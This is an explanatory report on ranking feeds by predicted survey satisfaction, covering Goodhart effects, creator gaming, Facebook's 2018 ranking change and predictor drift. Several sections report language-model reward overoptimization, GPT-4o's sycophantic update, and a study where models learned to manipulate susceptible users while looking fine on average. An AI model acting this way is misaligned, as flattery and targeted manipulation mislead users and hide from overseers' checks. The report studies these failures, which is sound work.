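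Bastani and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation of refugee resettlement. Governments have used predictions to assign refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. In the simulated population, no assignment could do better than chance, but the usual evaluation method, which relies on the model's own predictions, gave employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real resettlement had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were illusory, and one of the research groups has since made new estimates that don't depend on a model. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from a data-driven policy, 53 used a model to estimate them.

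A platform would make the same mistake if it cited a higher average Ŝ for the videos shown as evidence that a new ranker had raised satisfaction. Comparing real survey answers in a randomized experiment avoids this, although the experiment still has the nonresponse problems that Yildiz and colleagues simulated. Calibration can also get worse as the feed changes.

### Language models and learned scores

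The best measurements of the effects of stronger selection come from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would judge a response, then use its scores to select or improve responses. These scores correspond to Ŝ, and people's judgements correspond to S.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized against these proxies and measured how the gold score changed. One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write responses with higher proxy scores.

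They measured optimization by how far the selected responses depart from what the model would ordinarily write. The distance is d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score, R, started at 0 and followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

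The constant α describes how fast selection helps at first, and β describes how strongly errors reduce that gain as selection increases. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at 1.0 when picking from about 150 responses. Picking from 10 gives 0.83, and picking from 60,000 gives 0.66, which is worse than picking from 10 but better than not selecting. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

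"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the initial gap between proxy and gold scores to the regressional effect and the later decline in gold scores mainly to the extremal effect. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would have reduced the gains but never reversed them. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

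### Which errors make selection backfire

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what kind of error would make selection fail completely. They wrote the score as the true value V plus an error X and considered the items that score above a threshold t. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If X has light tails, like a normal distribution, and is independent of V, the average V of the selected items keeps growing as t rises, provided that V has no upper limit. If X has heavy tails and V doesn't, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. As t rises, the average V of the selected items then falls back to the average for all items, so extreme selection is no better than picking items at random.

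Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety if their size depends on the item. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, V has a standard deviation of 1. Items with a V between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. The errors average zero at every level of V. But about one item in 800 has a V between −1 and 1 and scores above 6 because of error, while only one in a billion has a V above 6. The average V of the selected items therefore stays below 1 however high the threshold, whereas with independent errors it would keep growing as the threshold rose. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because nearly all the items that pass very high thresholds are ones with error and a V just below 1.) The ten unfamiliar videos cause the same problem, because the errors are normal but larger for some items than for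 others.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. The earlier experiments had still shown a decline, so the researchers suggest that errors and true value were related in those experiments.

Newer work supports their emphasis on the top of the range but finds fewer failures in practice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the value of best-of-N selection as

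V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1,

where u is an item's rank by score (0.99 means higher than 99% of items) and Q(u) is the average true value of items at that rank. The factor N × uᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's rank. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so an error confined to that 1% can dominate the outcome. Gui and colleagues prove that picking from more candidates can lower the true value only if Q turns down somewhere. For errors that are independent of true value, and true values within fixed limits, they find three patterns:

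- Normally distributed errors: the true value keeps rising towards its maximum.
- Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially: it levels off above the average.
- Heavy-tailed errors: it eventually returns to the average.

If prediction errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst items, picking only the highest predictions can give worse results than choosing at random. The score could still look accurate. In one simulation where this happened, it put 83% of pairs in the right order.

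They then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per question. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average, and all six involved programming tasks. Only one combination met their strict test for accuracy that rises and then falls as the model picks from more responses. Its accuracy was highest with two responses and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three other combinations did worse than random choice at every number of responses above one. A decline could also begin beyond 32 responses, which they did not test.

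Both kinds of failure fit the classification in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which lists four things that can happen to the true value as selection gets stronger: it rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) qualifies the result on heavy tails. Even when the scores have heavy tails, selection can keep helping if good responses outnumber bad ones among the highest scores. This is consistent with the result from Kwa and colleagues, who assumed that the errors had much heavier tails than the true values, but it means that a platform can't tell from the distribution of Ŝ alone whether strong selection is safe. In tests by Gui and colleagues, two measures that used known correct answers identified the failures well, but a measure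 of the top scores' spread couldn't identify them.

### How far these results apply to a feed

Best-of-n resembles a ranker because both choose from a limited set of existing candidates with a fixed score. Reinforcement learning is a poorer comparison because it can produce responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, while a ranker can only show videos that someone has made. Gui and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for finite sets, which a platform could use directly by sorting each viewer's candidates by Ŝ, collecting answers at every rank, and checking whether the average answer drops near the top ranks. If it doesn't, a ranker that selects more strictly by Ŝ from sets of that size won't lower the average S.

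Other differences make a feed safer than the language-model experiments. A ranker fills many places, so one absurd prediction spoils only one of them. Ŝ is only one term in the value function. If Ŝ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense, but the predictor can still be wrong about unfamiliar videos. The platform also keeps receiving survey answers about what it shows and can use them to correct the predictor, while the reward models in these experiments stayed fixed.

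A feed is worse off in some ways. The two reward models that Gui and colleagues tested most closely on mathematics had full questions to read and ordered 74% and 81% of pairs correctly, while a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about 56%. Where predicted answers also help pick the candidates, as at Meta, some selection for error happens before the final ranking. Video makers can also exploit the ranker's errors. In a simulation in *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), repeated adaptation to a fixed ranker weakened the link between high-ranking features and quality in all six subject areas. Familiar videos can also add up to an unfamiliar feed, such as one that contains only soothing clips.

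No platform appears to have published an experiment that raises the weight on Ŝ in steps and reports people's actual answers at each step. Meta's tests show that a modest use of predicted answers can raise real ratings, so the gains seem to outweigh the errors at that weight. Li and colleagues found the rise and fall at Kuaishou by varying a training setting, not the weight on Ŝ in a finished ranker. Without such an experiment, it remains unknown how much further any platform could raise the weight before S began to fall.

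### Remedies and their costs

A small weight on Ŝ limits the damage from errors by limiting the influence of the survey as a whole. Suppose the value function adds Ŝ to an engagement term that has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to satisfaction. In the example with ten unfamiliar videos, about 1.4 of them reach the top ten when Ŝ has a weight of 5, and only 0.2 when it has a weight of 1. But the average true answer of the top ten also falls, from 0.33 to 0.10.

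Even so, a separate weight has an advantage over building caution into the predictor. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that it is usually better to train a model to give calibrated probabilities and apply preferences afterwards. If training penalizes some errors more heavily, the model may stop distinguishing between cases that a later rule would have treated differently. The argument holds under certain conditions, including that whoever uses the predictions can apply the best rule to them. A platform can revise a weight in its value function at any time, unless its ranker, like Kuaishou's EASQ, has no separate term for Ŝ.

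**Capped boosts.** The Meta system that Bakhshi and colleagues describe gives the same boost to every video with an Ŝ above 0.76. The table applies a similar rule to the example, treating every prediction above 0.4 as 0.4. About 25 videos then tie for the highest score, and the ranker chooses among them at random. The table also includes a penalty for uncertainty.

| Rule | Average true answer, top 10 | Average true answer, top 1 |
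|---|---|---|
| Highest Ŝ | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Ŝ capped at 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Ŝ minus its uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Unfamiliar videos left out | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The cap nearly triples the value of the first place without lowering that of the top ten, because only 10% of the tied videos are unfamiliar. But if all 1,000 predictions had been calibrated, the same cap would have lowered the top ten from 0.53 to 0.47 and the first place from 0.65 to 0.47, since the ranker could no longer place excellent videos above good ones. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about limiting rewards in general. If an automated stock trader's rewards had a ceiling, it would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

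Gui and colleagues tested a related measure, limiting the number of candidates. They used half of their data to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points in the six combinations where the top scores were misleading, and by less than 1 point on average across all 65. A milder method, which chooses partly at random but favours high-ranked responses, did about as well. In a feed, fewer candidates means less choice, including for viewers whose answers are predicted well.

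**Penalties for uncertainty.** A cautious ranker could subtract an estimate of the likely error:

adjusted score = Ŝ − k × uncertainty

In the example, if the uncertainty is 0.6 for unfamiliar videos and 0 for familiar ones, and k = 1, the number of unfamiliar videos in the top ten falls from 2.1 to 0.4. An unfamiliar video ranks first 18% of the time instead of 78%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this approach, known as pessimism, to best-of-N selection in language models.

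The uncertainty is hard to estimate. A common method is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree, but predictors that share features and training data can make the same mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* reviews earlier work which found that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. The penalty also lowers the scores of anything new, whether or not the prediction is wrong. If the ten extreme predictions in the example had been right, the penalty would have lowered the average true answer of the first video from 0.95 to about 0.8. This would mostly hurt new makers and small language communities, and because the ranker would seldom show their videos, the platform would collect few answers that could reduce the uncertainty.

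The platform can collect more answers where predictions are high and data is scarce. Only about two of the ten unfamiliar videos reach the top ten, so it can concentrate its surveys on those. Twenty-five answers are enough to estimate a video's average to within about 0.2, which is precise enough to detect that the predictions for these two are about 0.8 too high. At a 2% response rate, getting 25 answers for each video takes 2,500 surveys in total, and each survey requires someone to watch a video that is probably no better than average. If disappointed viewers skip the survey, the answers will also make these videos look better than they are.

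Fresh answers help with the extremal effect more than with the regressional one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives a formula for training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same throughout, the gold score rises by β × d × log k, and the regressional part of the loss doesn't change. The researchers didn't test the formula. In a feed, surveying viewers only about the videos with the highest predictions also corrects overestimates but not underestimates. An unfamiliar video is as likely to get a prediction of −0.8 as one of 0.8, and if it gets −0.8, the platform will never ask viewers about it, even if they would have loved it.

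## Content made to score well on predicted satisfaction

In the examples so far, the videos stay the same whatever the ranker does. But people make videos and posts to reach an audience, so a ranker that favours high Ŝ gives them a reason to change what they make. Gaming here means changing content so that Ŝ rises and S does not. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

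Suppose a baker's video about sourdough has an Ŝ of 0.7. She could have got that score in several ways:

- By accident: the predictor overrates videos with warm colours, and her kitchen happens to be orange. Viewers' true answers average 0.5.
- By improvement: she cut a dull two-minute introduction, and the true answers rose to 0.7 as well.
- By gaming: she noticed that warm-coloured videos do well and tinted hers orange. The true answers still average 0.5.

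The accidental error and the gamed one raise a video's score by the same amount, but the gamed one can spread. If one kitchen in a hundred happens to be orange, about ten of a ranker's 1,000 candidates benefit by luck, and that number stays stable. Once bakers learn that an orange tint raises scores, it could be 300. Orange videos may also have been slightly better at first, because careful people light their kitchens well, but the colour stops indicating quality once people add the tint to any video.

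A platform could look for gaming by comparing the gap between Ŝ and S in high-scoring videos made before it introduced the predictor with the gap in those made after. Nobody could have designed the older videos to score well on the predictor, so its errors on them are accidental.

### When a feature invites gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Books are cheap compared with whatever makes a child do well, which gives parents a reason to game the measure.

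For a feed, the condition has two parts. Changing a feature is worthwhile if

(rise in Ŝ) × (value to the maker of each point of Ŝ) > cost of the change

and it is more attractive than improving the video if it costs less per point of Ŝ. Say that a rise of 0.1 brings the baker extra views worth $100. She could get it by retesting the recipe and filming again for $300, or by adding the tint for $5. She will add the tint. If tinting cost $400, she would leave the video alone, and colour would remain as good a sign of quality as it was before.

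Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. One player publishes a rule that accepts or rejects, and the other can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person will bear any cost below 2 to get accepted. If the cost of a change depends only on how much more costly the new state is than the old one, the best rule is a threshold on how costly a person's state is, set high enough to allow for gaming. When each feature has a fixed cost per unit, this rule weights features by that cost, so a feature that anyone can change at no cost gets no weight.

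The boost that Bakhshi and colleagues describe at Meta has a threshold of this kind, since every video with an Ŝ above 0.76 gains the same amount. Tricks can therefore help a video at 0.72 a lot but do nothing for one at 0.80. If makers are willing to use tricks that raise Ŝ by as much as 0.06, every video that started above 0.70 ends up with the boost. Moving the threshold to 0.82 would restore the original selection, but a video that scores 0.78 without tricks would then need them to get the boost. The model doesn't include this burden as a loss to the platform. It also measures accuracy using the features from before makers changed anything, so it treats the baker's shorter introduction and her orange tint alike.

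In tests on review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumptions about how much effort gaming takes were somewhat wrong. A platform would find that effort harder to estimate for satisfaction, because the same change takes very different amounts of effort for a studio and a teenager with a phone. The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. Video makers see such results every day in their view counts.

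### Four ways to raise a score

| What the maker does | Effect on Ŝ | Effect on S |
|---|---|---|
| Raises engagement signals that the predictor uses | Up | None, or down |
| Copies the look of highly rated videos | Up | None, unless the look itself pleases people |
| Places an emotional lift just before the question | Up, as answers come in | Up |
| Asks viewers for good ratings | Up, as answers come in | Up if people change their answers, none if fans merely reply more often |

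Engagement signals are the easiest target because many predictors take estimated likes and comments as inputs. A maker can write "comment with your birth month" under a video. If the model learns that such videos get comments, it might raise its estimated chance of a comment from 2% to 12%. A predictor with a weight of 4 on that input would then add 0.4 to its internal sum, which would raise a video's Ŝ from 0.50 to 0.60 even though typing a birth month doesn't make anyone happier.

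People can also manipulate these predictions to lower other people's scores. Sethuraman and colleagues explain that Facebook combines surveys with actions such as hiding and reporting posts to predict what people won't want to see. A group that dislikes a publisher could coordinate to report its posts, which would lower their predicted value for everyone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people often report and block content strategically to influence what others see. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, and some have explored giving each user a trust score.

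Whether copying a look counts as gaming depends on the survey question. Pinterest asked people how visually pleasing an image was, so a maker who learns to photograph wool like the top-rated craft images improves what the survey measures, and S rises with Ŝ. If Pinterest had asked whether the pattern was worth knitting, the same photograph could raise Ŝ for a pattern that doesn't work.

Content that gives viewers an emotional lift is harder to classify. Meta asks its questions right after the video, so a maker could end a dull minute with five seconds of a soldier coming home to his dog. Kuaishou asks during playback, so the clip would have to appear earlier. Viewers who feel moved may honestly give a better answer. This isn't gaming in the narrow sense, because the survey answer (S) does improve and a perfect predictor would reward the video. The error is the gap between S and well-being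 (W), and a platform could catch it only with a later question, such as YouTube's about the past week.

A request for good ratings can change what viewers answer or which viewers answer. At Kuaishou's rates, a million views lead to at most 100 answers. Suppose 50 would be favourable and 50 unfavourable. If the request persuades ten of the unhappy respondents to answer favourably, 60% of the answers are favourable, and S itself changes. If it changes no one's opinion but doubles the reply rate of satisfied viewers, there are 100 favourable answers and 50 unfavourable ones, so 67% are favourable, but only Ŝ changes. One such video hardly affects a predictor that learns from features shared by thousands of videos, but it would be affected if all cooking channels made a habit of asking.

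### Competition between creators

A maker who games also has to keep the audience from leaving. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each choose an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming tricks, g, and compete to be shown. In their simplest example:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg, where γ is between 0 and 1

value to the user = q − g/t + α

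Tricks take less effort than quality but raise engagement just as much. Users dislike tricks, but those with a higher tolerance t dislike them less. The value a user gets from content made with no effort is α. The platform shows the user the most engaging item that they would not rather skip.

If all users are alike, higher-quality content also uses more clickbait tricks. When t and α both equal 1, a creator can use one unit of tricks without any quality, but 1.5 units require 0.5 units of quality to keep the user watching, and each further unit of tricks requires one more unit of quality.

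Quality falls when tricks take more effort. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so nobody puts in more than 1 unit of effort. When tricks take no effort, a creator can produce one unit of quality along with the two units of tricks needed to compete. When each unit of tricks takes 0.1 units of effort (γ = 0.1), the maximum quality drops to about 0.82 units, and at γ = 0.5 it drops to a third of a unit. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

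If a platform ranks by engagement and tricks take creators no effort, creators add them until users are indifferent between watching and leaving, so users gain nothing. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality, and users would get α, the value of content with neither. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and α is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. In a variant of the model with two kinds of users, either method can be better for users.

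Immorlica and colleagues drew their evidence from 1,730 Twitter users who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized and chronological feeds. They used the anger that readers saw in a tweet to measure tricks and its number of favourites to measure quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalized feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. This is weak support, because favourites are themselves engagement. Anger and favourites would also be correlated if anger simply attracted favourites and quality played no part.

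Immorlica and colleagues treat surveys as part of the remedy. In their model, when users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by quality can bring a platform more engagement than ranking by engagement does. Quality is hard to observe, so they suggest collecting sparse feedback from users as a noisy measure of it.

One can extend their example to a predictor that is partly fooled. Suppose the platform ranks by Ŝ alone and Ŝ equals the value to the user plus an error of δ for each unit of tricks. A unit of quality costs 1 and raises Ŝ by 1. A unit of tricks costs γ and raises Ŝ by δ − 1/t. Tricks are then the better buy only if

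δ > 1/t + γ

With t at 2 and γ at 0.1, tricks would raise a predicted score with less effort than quality only if the predictor overrated each unit of tricks by more than 0.6. Even a mediocre predictor could keep its error below that, whereas under engagement ranking tricks always take less effort than quality. But the protection depends on viewers minding the trick. Hardly anybody minds an orange tint, so 1/t is close to zero. A tint also takes almost no effort to add, so a slight error in the predictor is enough to fill the feed with it.

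### Rewriting documents for a fixed ranker

The CHASE simulation by Gao and colleagues shows what can happen when documents are repeatedly rewritten to resemble the top-ranked ones. It covers six subject areas (retail, video games, books, web search, news and debate), with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query. A language model ranks the documents for each query. A simple statistical model then identifies the five of 25 measurable features, such as length, headings or the density of statistics, that best distinguish the top 10%. Another language model rewrites about 29% of the other documents to bring them closer to the top 10% on those features. This repeats for 20 rounds, and a third language model judges the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

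Gao and colleagues tracked the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its judged quality. It fell in all six areas, by 0.018 for books, 0.107 for web search and 0.068 on average. To test whether rewriting alone caused the decline, they also ran a version in which documents moved towards randomly chosen features. In that version, the correlation barely changed for retail and rose slightly for debate, whereas in the main simulation it fell by 0.047 and 0.065 respectively. For news it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 in the main simulation, so rewriting alone may explain about a third of that decline.

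The documents didn't get clearly worse. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and improved in retail. The winning features became less correlated with quality, but the correlation had been low from the start (0.11 for retail and 0.16 for news). The five features can also differ from round to round, so part of the decline may come from measuring different features.

CHASE is an indirect test of survey-based ranking. Its ranker is a language model that wasn't trained on survey answers and doesn't learn from its mistakes. Its simulated creators see what works more clearly than real creators do, but they don't plan ahead or respond to each other's plans. The rewriting model is also instructed to preserve facts, which a real publisher may not do. In an audit of 3,472 rewrites, 93% passed every integrity check.

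### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The closest large real-world case is Facebook's change to its News Feed in early 2018. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interactions between friends and family, which he said were better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling throughout 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

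Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP was worth 30 points. A comment, message or reshare counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Messages and reshares also counted if they included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

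These weights rested only partly on survey answers. The team had little more than a month to choose them, and surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. According to an internal note that Metz quotes, the answers "helped validate" and "fine tune" the company's other findings, above all on how much the relationship between two people should count. The team also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to estimate how many new posts people would go on to write, which measures activity on Facebook rather than how meaningful people found it. The fivefold weight for emoji seems to have had a different origin. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, date it to 2017 and attribute it to the theory that posts with many emoji kept people engaged.

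The survey also asked about kinds of interaction in general, which makes it what this report calls a user-level survey. It could show that people value comments from friends, but not whether the comments under a particular post were the kind they had in mind. The formula gave "what a beautiful baby she is" and "you people make me sick" the same 30 points. Before the multiplier, a publisher's gardening tip with 100 likes scored 100 points, while a post with ten likes and 20 furious comments scored 610.

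In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly every white person has supposedly made. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

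Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

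All of these people had a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns nastily would rather hold someone else responsible. But Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage. In November 2018, one of them examined BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip that showed divisive topics doing well and the "angry" emoji dominating many pages, but cautioned that such content might have risen anyway.

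These examples include both accidental selection and gaming. BuzzFeed wrote the post about white people for its own reasons, and the ranker then ranked it highly. The Polish party changed its posts deliberately, according to its own team.

As early as the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in repeated surveys that their feeds had got worse, but the company was slow to act. In the spring of 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts for their predicted reshares. According to an internal memo, however, Zuckerberg would not launch a wider version if it materially lowered the interaction score. Facebook had by then cut the "angry" emoji to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero that October. It also planned to stop counting some worthless interactions, such as single-character comments.

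Its experiments, by contrast, were poorly suited to finding the problem. Holdback tests in 2018 found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking, and found no difference in well-being. But users in a holdback see posts by the same publishers and parties as everyone else. If a party turns to attacks because of the new ranker, users on the old one also see the attacks, so comparing the groups misses that part of the harm. Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments of this kind measure effects on viewers but not on the people who produce the content. To include those effects, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and compare the results with those in other countries or languages.

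### How far random sampling protects the answers

Facebook's publishers were exploiting an engagement formula that surveys had helped to shape, but no case of producers gaming a predictor of item-level survey answers appears to be publicly documented. Cunningham and colleagues describe people gaming engagement signals and user controls but give no example involving surveys. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. Producers see their view counts but not the predicted score Ŝ, so they may exploit a predictor without knowing that it exists, and a platform that discovered this would have little reason to disclose it.

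Surveys have some protection against manipulation because the platform decides whom to ask, whereas anyone can like or report a video right away. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) describes an early use of this advantage at Facebook. Viral hoaxes collected many comments and reshares, which would normally count as signs of interest in the ranking. Facebook showed people a viral post next to another post and asked which they would rather see. If most preferred the other post, the viral one could move down in people's feeds.

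The protection that sampling gives depends on who answers the surveys. Suppose 50,000 ordinary people watch a video and its maker recruits another 1,000 to help or harm it. The platform surveys 0.5% of views, and ordinary viewers answer 2% of the surveys they receive.

| Signal | From ordinary viewers | From recruits | Recruits' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports (1 ordinary viewer in 10,000) | 5 | 1,000 | 99.5% |
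| Likes (1 ordinary viewer in 50) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Survey answers, if recruits reply as rarely as others | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Survey answers, if recruits always reply | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Surveys are far safer than reports. They are also safer than likes, unless the recruits reply to every survey they get, in which case they supply half of the answers because most other people don't reply. Inverse propensity weighting could correct this. If the response model predicts that the recruits always reply, each of their answers counts once and each ordinary answer counts 50 times, so the recruits' share of the weighted answers falls back to 2%. But if the platform clips its weights, as Google did, so that every answer counts at least 33 times, the recruits' share is still 40%.

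Five biased answers still have little effect on a predictor trained on many thousands. The greater weakness is that the predictor scores every video from its features, even when a view leads to no survey. If comments containing birth months raise Ŝ, a maker can raise the score by prompting viewers to post them, without biasing any survey answers.

A platform can check its predictions directly for the most popular videos, as Facebook did with viral posts. At Kuaishou's rates, ten million views produce up to 1,000 answers about one video, enough to measure its share of favourable answers to within about three percentage points. The check works best on the videos that have gained most from gaming, but only after millions of people have watched them. A channel that publishes a thousand gamed videos with 10,000 views each gets about one answer per video, so the platform would have to pool the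 channel's answers to detect the gaming.

### When the optimizer writes the content

A feed ranker depends on other people to produce content that exploits its errors, but a chatbot trained on user feedback can produce such content itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small-scale test had suggested that users liked the new version.

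Those ratings were volunteered, so they resemble likes more than sampled surveys. But sampling wouldn't have removed the main difficulty. People who enjoy flattery will also say so when asked at random, so flattery raises S, as the soldier's dog does.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily have missed the manipulation.

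## How the predictor drifts from the answers people would give

A predictor can get worse even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Drift is a growing gap between the predicted answer Ŝ and the true answer S. A predictor that overrated every video by 0.02 in January and by 0.1 in December has drifted, while one that overrated every video by 0.1 all year is biased but hasn't drifted.

Several kinds of change can cause this:

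- New content: makers invent a format that the training data didn't contain, and the predictor has to guess from features it shares with older formats.
- Changed users: an app for students spreads to their parents, or the students grow older, and people with the same recorded features now give different answers.
- A changed question or interface: the platform replaces "Are you satisfied with this video?" with "Was this video worth your time?" S changes overnight, although nobody's opinion of any video has changed.
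- The ranker's own effect: the ranker influences what people see, which videos they answer questions about, and perhaps what they enjoy.

The gap between predicted and actual answers grows only if videos the predictor is wrong about become more common, or if people's answers about familiar videos change. A change in the mix of videos doesn't cause drift by itself. If the predictor is right about both cooking and comedy, for example, it stays right when cooking grows from half of the feed to 80%.

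*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift "performative" if a model's own predictions cause it and "intrinsic" if anything else does. Ordinary drift detectors detect when new data stops resembling old data, but they can't tell the two kinds apart. The difference matters because a retrained predictor can catch up with a change from outside, but if the ranker caused the change, the new predictor may change the data again. For example, drift caused by a new post format is intrinsic if the format arrived from another app, and performative if creators took it up because the ranker favoured it.

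### How retraining preserves early mistakes

Survey answers can correct a score that is too high but seldom one that is too low, because few people see the videos the ranker has demoted. When the predictor is retrained, it learns little about those videos and gives them similar low scores, so the ranker keeps demoting them.

Suppose an app has four kinds of video, and the ranker fills the feed equally with the two kinds that have the highest predicted score, Ŝ. After each round, the platform replaces each kind's score with the average of the new answers about it, or keeps the old score if there are none. Answers are honest and plentiful. In round 3, the makers of travel videos happen to get better at making them.

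| | True share satisfied | Ŝ in round 1 | Ŝ in round 2 | Ŝ in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy (shown) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cooking (shown) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chess (not shown) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Travel (not shown) | 0.50, then 0.65 in round 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average error, kinds shown | | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error, all kinds | | 0.0875 | 0.05 | 0.0875 |

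The first retraining makes the predictor more accurate by correcting its score for comedy. But nobody sees the chess videos, so the platform gets no answers showing that viewers would like them best. When the travel videos improve, the average error across all four kinds returns to its original level. The platform's checks still show an error of zero because they use only answers about comedy and cooking. The feed satisfies 57.5% of viewers in every round, although showing chess and travel videos together would satisfy 67.5% in round 3.

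Real rankers are less strict, so some viewers, mostly chess fans, would still see chess videos. The predictor could also learn a little about chess from related topics.

The loop can also create new mistakes. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe pointed out that it is hard to infer how engagement and quality are related from items that a ranker has already selected for both. For example, a ranker might choose from 400 videos, 100 for each combination of high or low clicks and good or bad quality, so that clicks and quality are unrelated. It shows every video except those with low clicks and bad quality. Among the videos shown, half of those with high clicks are good, and so are all of those with low clicks. A predictor trained on these videos using only clicks would therefore rate every low-click video as good, and the next ranker would promote low-click videos,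 including the 100 bad ones that the last ranker had kept out.

Pinterest ran into this kind of feedback loop with engagement data. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that adding the first trained ranking model to a feature that suggests similar images raised saves and clicks by over 30%. That model was trained on logs from when a simpler system chose and ordered the images. Over the next few months, the logs came to reflect only images that the new model had ranked highly. A model with the same features, trained on the latest logs, couldn't beat the one already in use. The engineers suspected that the images in the training data no longer resembled those the model had to rank.

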